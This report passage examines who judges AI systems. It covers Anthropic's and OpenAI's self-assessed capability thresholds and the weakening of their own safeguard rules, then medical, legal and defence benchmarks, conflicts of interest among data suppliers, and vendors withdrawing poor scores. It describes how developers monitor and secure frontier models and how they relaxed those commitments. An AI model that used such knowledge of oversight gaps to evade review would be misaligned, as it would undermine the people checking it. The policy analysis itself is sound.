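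METR published its review on November 5. On November 10, Anthropic, then preparing to sell shares to the public, told the US securities regulator in a filing that it had met the threshold. In an earlier version of the filing, it had said only that it might meet the threshold imminently. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as relying on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on anything it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said that this model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

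As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The definition allows for this by counting a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects, so no test score could have settled the matter. Anthropic had to forecast its own progress, and METR could question that forecast only because the company had given it confidential data. Once Anthropic declares the threshold met, its policy calls for stronger security, closer monitoring of its internal work and outside review of its Risk Reports. The policy calls for a pause only if one of the conditions about competitors also applies.

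### Astra reaches OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI faced a similar decision about cybersecurity in August 2026. Under its framework, a model is Critical if it could, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems. A model is also Critical if it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. At this level, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

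On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. Staff had come to that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and large gains in internal evaluations over the previous few days. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

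On September 1 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level, as it recounted in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran the evaluations and decided that the results met the definition. Less than four weeks after its first warning, it also decided that its safeguards were strong enough to begin releasing the model. The second decision mattered more to the public, because without it the Critical rating would have kept the model off the market. Outside testing before release did not settle either question. SecureBio, for example, spent its four days with Astra on biology.

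The case partly supports self-assessment. OpenAI announced a result that could delay a valuable product, and did so the morning after reaching it. It also acted as a precaution, without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold. But an outsider who sees only the announcement cannot tell whether another evaluator would have reached the same conclusion weeks earlier, or would have accepted the safeguards.

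### Harms that developers leave to others

All three frameworks deal with catastrophic or severe harm. Anthropic handles other problems through its usage rules and its research on social effects, which have no comparable thresholds. Developers are therefore freer to choose whether to test for bias, loss of privacy or environmental damage, and whether to publish the results.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined what developers and others had published on such harms, using 186 reports that developers had issued with their models and 183 sources that evaluated models after release. They also interviewed developers about why they reported or left out a subject.

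Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time in important areas, including bias and environmental impact. Academics, non-profits and other outside evaluators reported more broadly and rigorously on bias, harmful content and differences in performance between groups of people.

Only a developer can say with authority where its training data came from, what it spent, what computing equipment it used, or who labelled and moderated content. In the interviews, developers said they often gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped to sell a product or satisfied a regulation.

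The study measured what developers reported, so it can't show how many ran tests without publishing the results. A developer's report also covers a whole model, so it will naturally treat bias in less depth than an academic paper on that subject. Neither point explains why developers' reporting on bias and the environment declined. Tests that only outsiders run usually come after the model's release, too late to affect the decision to release it.

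### The case for developers and the case against

Developers know their models better than anyone else. They see results from unreleased models, and they know which tests have stopped being informative. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each one. Instead, it required its staff to make a case that a model was still far from a threshold. A test written into law in 2023 would probably have been obsolete by 2026.

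Companies can also act faster than most regulators could. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and OpenAI published its warning about Astra within a day.

Secrecy is another reason to keep the work in-house. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may itself contain useful instructions, and information about research methods can also be sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go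 faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that good practice at one company attracts staff and customers until others copy it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then take more interest. This is his account of his own company. The spread of safety policies from one developer to at least twelve is consistent with it, although the Seoul commitments also pushed companies to publish. GovAI notes that the frameworks later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

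One objection to this arrangement is that a company sets its own deadlines, judges how serious its own lapses are, and can then change the deadlines. In 2024, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts. It disclosed these lapses itself and judged that they posed minimal risk. It then concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Its reasons may have been good, since it said the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

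In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer required protecting a model against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied the standard for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would add little. It did not need outside approval for the change, though an outside reviewer might have agreed with it.

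Vague wording creates a similar problem. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the 2025 version for its clearer structure and attention to risks from models used inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards generally did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that they worked, so the framework fell short of a real commitment. The same revision allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI said so publicly and judged that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Anthropic's version 3.0 went further in the same direction ten months later. If several developers make their promises depend on one another's conduct, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their rules.

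Developers' knowledge is a good reason to have them draft thresholds and supply the evidence. It is a weaker reason to let them make the final judgement, since METR was able to form its own view of Anthropic's threshold once it had confidential data and interviews with staff. Secrecy is a reason to keep dangerous details from the public, but a government institute can examine them in private, as the British and American institutes did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The argument that developers can decide faster is harder to answer, because a reviewer who needs 30 days cannot keep up with a company that reaches its conclusions overnight. An outside body with the power to reverse the decision could still review it afterwards.

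Anthropic does not defend the present arrangement as permanent. Amodei wants legislation on testing and auditing. According to the company's policy, the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers, deciding which companies must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough.

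## Tests for medicine, law and defence, 2024 to 2026

The developers' frameworks deal with catastrophes and have no thresholds for errors that hurt people one at a time, such as a chatbot telling someone with a brain haemorrhage to lie down in a dark room, or legal software missing a clause in a contract. Between 2024 and 2026 a developer, a university, a start-up and the Pentagon each tried to build tests for such errors. Whoever writes a test's criteria decides what a good answer is, and a hospital or law firm that buys a product because of its score accepts that decision.

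### HealthBench

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench to evaluate AI*, the company built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries and covered 26 specialties. Language models generated some of the conversations, and others came from people trying to provoke bad answers. The user may be a patient or a health worker. OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty and sorted them into seven themes, including emergencies and handling uncertainty.

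The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria. Some add points for things a good answer should include, and others deduct points for things it should avoid. A grader model, OpenAI's own GPT-4.1, checks whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the total divided by the maximum available. For example, a rubric might offer 20 points and deduct 5 for a dangerous suggestion. A thorough answer that earns 14 points but makes the suggestion scores 9 out of 20, or 45%, while a safe but brief answer that earns 8 points scores 40%. The dangerous answer therefore scores higher unless the physicians set a larger penalty.

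OpenAI controlled most of the steps in creating and checking HealthBench. It assembled the physicians, selected the conversations, chose the grader and organised the comparison between the grader and doctors, while the physicians wrote the rubrics. Fierce Healthcare's account does not explain how OpenAI recruited the physicians, and the published grading data identify them only by anonymous codes, so an outsider can't easily tell whose medical judgement the test represents. At the launch, OpenAI announced that language models "already outperform experts in writing responses" to the test's examples, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

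OpenAI published the conversations, rubrics and code, so others can run the test or change it. In October 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?* used them to test Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. GPT-4.1 graded 3,474 summaries against 41,180 criteria, using OpenAI's grading instructions unchanged. The researchers also recalculated the scores without the criteria about seeking medical care. An outside team ran this test on a competitor's product, but OpenAI's physicians and grader still determined what counted as a good answer.

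### How well the grader agrees with doctors

To check the grader, OpenAI also had physicians grade answers. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 of the 262 physicians and each concerning one answer and one criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

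OpenAI measured the grader using a score called macro F1. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physicians agreed with and the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader reproduced. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", and a perfect grader scores 1. Simple agreement would be misleading because 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met", so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them that often. Its macro F1 would be only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709.

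OpenAI also reported that the grader agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, with both rates ranging from 55% to 75%. This supports using the grader as a cheap substitute for one more physician. It is weaker evidence that the grader's scores are correct, since the physicians often disagreed about the correct verdict.

The comparison also covers only 34 consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations. In the study of Google's summaries, 85% of the criteria were each written for a single conversation. The grader may do just as well on those, but the physicians didn't grade answers against them.

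Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing a few unusually strict or lenient physicians would not have reduced disagreement much. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the rest came from the individual case. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, but genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. OpenAI could therefore reduce some of the disagreement by writing fuller conversations, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

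Agreement between graders can also depend on which model wrote the answer. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, had two separate groups of physicians grade the same answers. The two groups agreed poorly on 5 to 7% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but on almost 29% for Claude Opus 4.6. Ranking models as if all scores were equally reliable would hide this difference.

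*GAPS* (2025) makes the more basic objection that HealthBench's physicians chose and weighted their criteria without a transparent rationale, and that nothing formally links those criteria to clinical guidelines. A high score therefore does not establish that the advice follows the best medical evidence. *GAPS* has a competing interest, because it proposes a rival benchmark that generates its rubrics from guidelines. That approach would shift authority from physicians whom a developer selects to the bodies that write guidelines.

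### OpenAI scores its own product for doctors

In 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians together with a harder test, HealthBench Professional. The test has 525 conversations about consultations, medical writing and research, with 1,135 grading criteria. About a third of the conversations came from doctors looking for weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

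ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, the same underlying model without the clinical tools scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had built the benchmark and tested its own models on it. OpenAI answered that the data are public and that its models also lead on outside tests, including Stanford's MedHELM and *Medmarks* (2026), a newer open-source suite of medical benchmarks.

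The public data made an outside check possible. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) examined criteria that bundle several requirements together. For example, if a criterion gives 6 points for mentioning at least one of three warning signs, an answer that mentions one gets all 6. If that criterion were split into three worth 2 points each, the same answer would get 2. When the researchers split such criteria and regraded the same answers, scores on the affected conversations fell by 15.9 points in one comparison. Splitting criteria that required "all of the following" raised scores, because partial answers now earned some points.

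Splitting both kinds lowered the overall scores of six models by 0.6 to 2.9 points but didn't change their ranking. The problem therefore matters to a hospital that requires a minimum score, but not to one that only wants to know which of the six is best. Dixit and Hosseini also acknowledge that the physician may have meant exactly "at least one of", and that clinicians would have to judge which version better reflects a good answer.

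Several of HealthBench's creators have also written MentalHealthBench, which has 1,215 conversations in eleven languages. Of its 5,262 criteria, 39% are penalties.

### MedHELM

Bedi, Cui and colleagues at Stanford and Microsoft took a different approach in *MedHELM*, also released in May 2025. They argued that HealthBench treats a model like a telephone advice line. The model gives one reply and cannot wait for answers to its questions, and the rubrics reward cautious, exhaustive replies. A doctor who wants help with referrals, billing codes or patient notes needs a different test.

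The team drew a list of 98 tasks from a review of earlier research, then expanded it to 121 after comments from 29 clinicians in 14 specialties. It assembled 35 benchmarks to cover the main groups of tasks. Seventeen already existed and 13 were new, mostly using real patient records. The nine models it tested did best at writing notes and communicating with patients. They did worst at administration, scoring between 0.53 and 0.63 out of 1, a weakness that exam questions would not have revealed.

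MedHELM grades open-ended answers with a jury of three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, to reduce the influence of any single developer. But all three were also among the nine models tested, so each helped grade its own answers.

There is also much less evidence that the jury agrees with clinicians than there is for HealthBench's grader. Twenty clinicians rated 56 answers from two of the 35 benchmarks. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, compared with an average of 0.43 between clinicians. The 95% interval around 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69, which is too wide to support Bedi and colleagues' conclusion that the jury surpassed the clinicians. On one of the two benchmarks, the jury did worse than the clinicians, 0.31 against 0.46.

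MedHELM does not depend on a single developer for its criteria, but the team behind it has its own interests. Microsoft sells AI products for healthcare, and Stanford's hospital system supplied private data. The team kept 14 of the benchmarks private to protect patients and prevent contamination, so outsiders cannot inspect them. A Stanford research centre maintains the ranking and chooses which models to test, according to *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025). MedHELM is harder for outsiders to check than HealthBench, but it covers more of what hospitals do.

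### The assurance laboratories that did not open

A hospital cannot learn from either benchmark how a product will work on its own patients. In late 2023 the leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group of hospitals, technology companies and medical societies, proposed a national network of "assurance labs" that would test products before hospitals bought them. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that CHAI's founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million. CHAI wanted about 30 labs, spread across the country so that they could test products on different populations. The Biden administration supported the idea because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lacked the staff to do the testing.

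Critics objected to who would run the labs. Some labs would have been in academic medical centres, and the coalition's members included Microsoft, Google and Amazon, so a lab could have tested a product that competed with one from its own institution or a fellow member. At a May 2024 hearing, the Republican congresswoman Mariannette Miller-Meeks said the plan showed signs of "regulatory capture", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*. Republican lawmakers then warned the FDA against handing its duties to a group in which small companies had no secure place. Two federal officials gave up their non-voting seats on CHAI's board in July 2024.

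CHAI's Michael Pencina replied that hundreds of start-ups were members and that the group had "no interest in pushing a certain regulation", Fierce Healthcare reported. Broad membership would not settle which results a lab had to disclose. In October 2024 about 80 representatives of member organisations were still discussing who the labs' customers would be, who would pay for tests, and how the labs would declare conflicts of interest.

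The plan collapsed early in 2025. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, later called it a misstep and said that hospitals had turned out to want help monitoring products they already used. One of the country's best-funded hospitals had told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. CHAI turned to recommending companies that sell such monitoring. One project close to the original idea survived, in which a company called BeeKeeper AI tests heart failure software on patient data from two medical schools.

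The political attack that followed therefore does not fully explain the failure. In October 2025 the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, wrote that the government would not let CHAI act as an unofficial regulator or make taxpayers fund assurance labs. Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition. Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* reported that CHAI had certified two labs, far short of a national network. One of CHAI's partner companies said that by February 2026 CHAI had asked partners to stop calling themselves CHAI-certified.

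Other organisations have taken over parts of the job. The American Heart Association is working on a smaller lab for heart disease software. URAC, a non-profit that accredits healthcare organisations, launched an AI programme in September 2025. Its head, Shawn Griffin, argued that hospitals and vendors with money in AI cannot easily police themselves (Periop Leader, 2025). URAC has a stake in that argument because it offers outside oversight.

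The US health department has asked for views on AI in clinical care. Paubox's *HHS says trust not technology is the barrier to AI in clinical* (2026) reports that the department had received more than 7,000 comments by February 2026, and that its officials said in June that healthcare organisations wanted coordination and guidance on governance before they would trust the tools. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) noted that the request had also covered how the government pays for care, but that the department left this out of its June presentation. Payment could have given hospitals a strong reason to demand a particular test. In mid-2026 the department was still reporting the responses, and hospitals had to decide for themselves which test scores to trust.

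### The Vals Legal AI Report

Law firms were also testing products one by one. In Legaltech Hub's *Vals AI Releases Benchmarking Report Assessing Capabilities of Top Legal GenAI Platforms*, Nikki Shaver, who heads the legal technology analyst company, said it made no sense for each law firm to repeat that work. In February 2025 Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, published the first Vals Legal AI Report.

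Legaltech Hub helped design the study and draw up the list of law firms and vendors. The firms, including Reed Smith, Ogletree Deakins and four anonymous ones, contributed sample questions and documents, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. Buyers of legal software therefore had more influence over the content than its sellers. The study covered seven tasks, such as summarising documents and editing contracts. Lawyers did the same tasks to provide a baseline, and software from Vals AI compared all the responses, with their authorship hidden, against reference answers.

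The vendors' influence lay in choosing their tasks and being able to withdraw a product from one task or from the whole study. LexisNexis withdrew from everything except legal research, which Vals AI had postponed to a later report. LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that a major upgrade had made the results out of date (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). This may well be true, since vendors update such products often, but a vendor could also give this reason to avoid publishing a poor score.

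The averages are also hard to compare because vendors chose which tasks to enter. Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* advertises that the company's product, CoCounsel, had the highest average of any vendor, 79.5%. CoCounsel entered four of the seven tasks and beat the lawyers by more than 10 points in each. It did not enter contract editing or research in company filings, the two tasks in which the lawyers beat the AI tools. Only one product, Vecflow's Oliver, attempted the research in company filings.

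The second report, in October 2025, tested AI products on 200 questions about US law. LegalTechTalk reported that the organisers had planned for independent law librarians to grade the answers. Citations to valid legal sources counted for 40% of the score, and another 10% depended on whether a lawyer could pass the answer straight to a colleague or client. Vals AI reported that all the AI products scored between 74% and 78%, compared with 69% for the lawyers.

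Vals AI's legal research benchmark tested Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that all the market leaders were missing. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part but then did not want its results made public. Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* identified that vendor as vLex.

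Suppose six legal AI products would score 60, 65, 70, 75, 80 and 85, an average of 72.5, and the lawyers score 69. If the two weakest products withdraw, the published average rises to 77.5 and every product in the report beats the lawyers. Each published score would be correct, but readers would overestimate how well legal AI performs.

Vals AI could not make anyone take part, and Rayan Krishnan of Vals described recruiting participants as a "diplomatic mission". A right to withdraw probably brought in vendors who would otherwise have refused. A law firm that was a large enough customer could make participation a condition of buying a vendor's product.

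### The Pentagon's contract with Scale AI

The Pentagon is a large enough customer to commission its own test. In February 2024 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave the data supplier Scale AI a one-year contract to provide a framework for measuring language models, test sets for military support work such as organising the lessons in after-action reports, and real-time feedback for troops.

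DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing and evaluating large* (2024) describes a plan in which defence staff would help write questions and good answers. Several layers of review would check that each answer was as good as one from a competent person in the military. Scale AI would keep these examples away from the models and use them to test existing ones. It would then write a model card for each model, a short document on where it works well and where it fails. Much of the process would eventually run automatically, to give officials a quick first assessment of new models. The office also wanted models to alert officials when they went beyond the subjects on which Scale AI had tested them.

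Most of what the public knows about the contract comes from the company. Scale AI announced the work and called itself the leading test and evaluation partner for frontier AI companies. C4ISRNET's *Scale AI to evaluate large language models for Pentagon* (2024) corrected its description of the company's tasks on the day of the announcement. DefenseScoop's account gives no pass mark and names no outside reviewer. It lists OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among Scale AI's other partners, so the company could end up grading its own customers' models.

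Publishing the questions could reveal how the armed forces plan to use the models, but another part of the government could review the questions in private. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would be a natural reviewer. It helped to fund *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Lanus, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025), although DefenseScoop mentions no role for the office in Scale AI's work.

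### Who speaks for the people affected

| | HealthBench | MedHELM | Vals Legal AI Report | Scale AI's Pentagon framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the criteria | Physicians working with OpenAI | Stanford and Microsoft researchers | Vals AI and Legaltech Hub, with material from law firms | Scale AI and defence staff |
| Source of expert judgement | 262 physicians | 29 clinicians for the task list, 20 to check the jury | Lawyers and law librarians | Defence staff |
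| Who paid or supplied resources | OpenAI | Stanford and Microsoft | Vals AI and the law firms | The Pentagon |
| Who can review it | Anyone, using the public data | Anyone for the public parts; 14 benchmarks are private | Vals AI and its partners; vendors can withdraw | Defence staff |
| Voice of patients, clients or operators | Physicians judge on patients' behalf | Clinicians judge on patients' behalf | Law firms judge on clients' behalf | Defence staff help to write and judge the examples |

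The Pentagon's plan had people from the organisation that would use the models help write the test directly, while patients and clients had to rely on professionals to represent them. Relying on professionals makes sense for judging whether a dose or a citation is correct, but it is less convincing for judging whether an answer is clear. MedHELM had three language models rate clarity, and the legal study defined a readable answer as one that a lawyer could share.

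### When good scores did not carry over

The strongest evidence on this point comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which a person at home must decide how to respond to symptoms, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms in each scenario. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search.

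Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did clearly better than the people using the models at naming a condition, and no worse at choosing an action.

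Information got lost in both directions between people and the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely. People then often failed to pick the right option from the model's suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

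Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They first scored the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20%. They then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results were only weakly related to the human ones. This matters for HealthBench, which also uses artificial conversations, although the study did not test HealthBench.

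*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) used the same study to estimate how much a better benchmark could help. Replacing the doctors' descriptions with patients' own lowered accuracy from 95% to 83%, and spreading the information over a conversation lowered it to 64%. A benchmark could measure this 31-point drop, because its developers could collect realistic messages and conversations. The remaining 30-point drop, to 34%, came from what people did with the answers, which a test of the model alone cannot measure. The split is approximate, and another study could produce a different one.

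GPT-4o was almost two years old when Bean and colleagues published their study, and newer models may ask better questions. But the participants' difficulties were not mainly caused by gaps in the model's medical knowledge, so a higher exam score gives little reason to expect that those difficulties have gone away.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, gave health workers at two clinics in Nigeria a language model that commented on their plans for each patient. The workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes, without knowing which ones had involved the model, preferred the plans made with its help. Physicians at the clinics, however, saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. Laboratory tests showed that the workers ordered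 fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they did not detect significantly more disease.

Much like HealthBench's physicians, the academic physicians judged written answers without seeing the patient. Their approval did not predict whether patients got better care. The working paper has not been peer reviewed and covers only two clinics, so it suggests that this kind of evidence can mislead but does not show how often.

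A product can also do badly on a second test of a narrower danger. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. The following month, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, published a safety evaluation of the product, which Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the first independent one. They wrote 60 cases, presented each in 16 versions and compared the product's advice with the judgement of three physicians. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of true emergencies and overestimated that of 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. These were written cases too, so the results don't show what real users would have done with the advice.

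Some users get better results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 medical students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Those with the model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. The students worked from prepared cases and had enough training to judge the model's suggestions, whereas many of the people in the British study had to work out which symptoms mattered before they could ask a useful question.

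## Companies that sell training data begin to run the tests, 2024 to 2026

The Pentagon hired Scale AI as an examiner, but the company's main business was selling training data to developers. The people a data supplier pays to write examples and rubrics can also write test questions, so the supplier already has much of what it needs to become an examiner. If it becomes one, it grades products made by its customers or by companies it wants as customers.

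### Scale AI's leaderboards and the US institute

Scale AI set up a research group called the Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Lab (SEAL) in November 2023. Six months later it published the first SEAL leaderboards, which ranked frontier models on coding, mathematics, following instructions and working in several languages. Scale AI said in *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) that specialists in each subject wrote the questions from scratch and that it funded the work itself. It kept the questions private to prevent contamination.

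Developers could log the questions when their models were tested, so Scale AI ranked a developer's models only the first time any of them received a given set. Scale AI itself decided when the risk was low enough to make an exception for a major launch, and it showed those scores in grey with a warning. These exceptions covered the results likely to matter most commercially, because buyers care most about major launches.

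The company described itself as a neutral third party and said it planned to have trusted outside organisations help review its work. Its announcement carried two endorsements, both from people with links to the company. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which created the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam with Scale AI, and Craig Martell had led the Pentagon office that gave Scale AI its testing contract. Hendrycks argued, correctly, that developers have an incentive to game leaderboards, but an endorsement does not replace the outside review the company said it planned.

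In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute made Scale AI the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The institute and Scale AI's SEAL lab would write the criteria for subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding, and Scale AI would run the tests. Developers could decide whether to take part and whether to share their results with the institute, so they could keep a poor score private, as could the vendors that withdrew from Vals AI's legal reports.

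Scale AI argued that the arrangement would give small developers access to good testing and save governments the cost of building their own facilities. It also pointed out that developers could use the results to improve a model before release. One way to improve a model is to buy more training data, which Scale AI sells. The company did not announce any separation between the staff who would run the tests and the staff who sold the data.

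### Meta buys 49% of Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid about $15 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to join a Meta team trying to develop what the company called "superintelligence" (O'Brien, 2025). Meta trains its own frontier models, so it had a direct interest in the rankings that Scale AI produced.

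Customers soon began to leave. Verdict, citing Reuters, reported that Google, Scale AI's largest customer, planned to end the relationship. Google had provided $150 million of Scale AI's $870 million revenue in 2024, or about 17%, and had set aside $200 million for human-labelled data in 2025. ForkLog reported concerns that Meta would gain access to its competitors' work through Scale AI.

OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence of that concern. Its chief financial officer had said that OpenAI would continue working with Scale AI (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*). Within days, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out the work. But Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had started to reduce its reliance on Scale AI before Meta invested, and that Scale AI had met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs. OpenAI wanted more specialised expertise, and one of its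 new suppliers was Mercor.

The customers who left had their own secrets to protect, because a supplier can often infer from a developer's data orders which weaknesses the developer is trying to fix. That information is also useful to someone designing a test. None of these reports suggests that customers left because they thought the rankings were unfair.

In September 2025 Scale AI launched another ranking of models, SEAL Showdown, based on users' votes. As users chat with a model, the software occasionally shows them two answers from unnamed models and asks which they prefer. According to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), voters are unpaid but get free access to models that would typically cost them hundreds of dollars a month.

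The first results provide a rough check for favouritism. Three months after the deal, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) ranked Meta's Llama 4 Maverick joint last among 13 models, tied with OpenAI's o4-mini. Scale AI was evidently not giving its new part-owner a large advantage, but a small one is harder to rule out because it would not have lifted such a weak model far. The report does not mention Meta's stake, although it uses Llama 4 Maverick as the fixed point of its scoring scale. That choice does not affect the order of the models, but readers might still have wanted to know that Meta owned 49% of Scale AI.

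### Mercor, Surge AI and the tables at model launches

Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers, scientists and other specialists to help train models. Its clients include OpenAI and Anthropic, and investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. That autumn Mercor released the AI Productivity Index, or APEX, which tests models on work from investment banking, consulting, law and primary care medicine. Professionals wrote the tasks and rubrics, and language models graded the answers. In a 2026 version, APEX-Agents, models must complete longer assignments using files and software tools. Mercor published its tasks and rubrics, so outsiders can inspect the test, but developers can also train on it.

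Surge AI, another data supplier, built CoreCraft, a simulated company in which an AI agent does customer support work. It can be used for both testing and training. In 2026 Surge AI's researchers trained a model on some CoreCraft tasks, and its success rate on other CoreCraft tasks rose from about 25% to 37%. The model also improved on three benchmarks from other organisations, but by less, about 4 to 7 points.

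Developers cite tests like these when they launch models. In February 2026, Google's comparison table for Gemini 3.1 Pro included APEX-Agents and three tests that Scale AI had built alone or with partners: Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-bench Pro and MCP Atlas. OpenAI reported results on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, for GPT-5.2, and Anthropic has reported results on MCP Atlas, which measures how well models use software tools. Developers' reports reach many more people than a supplier's own website does, but outside researchers have found errors in Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Pro.

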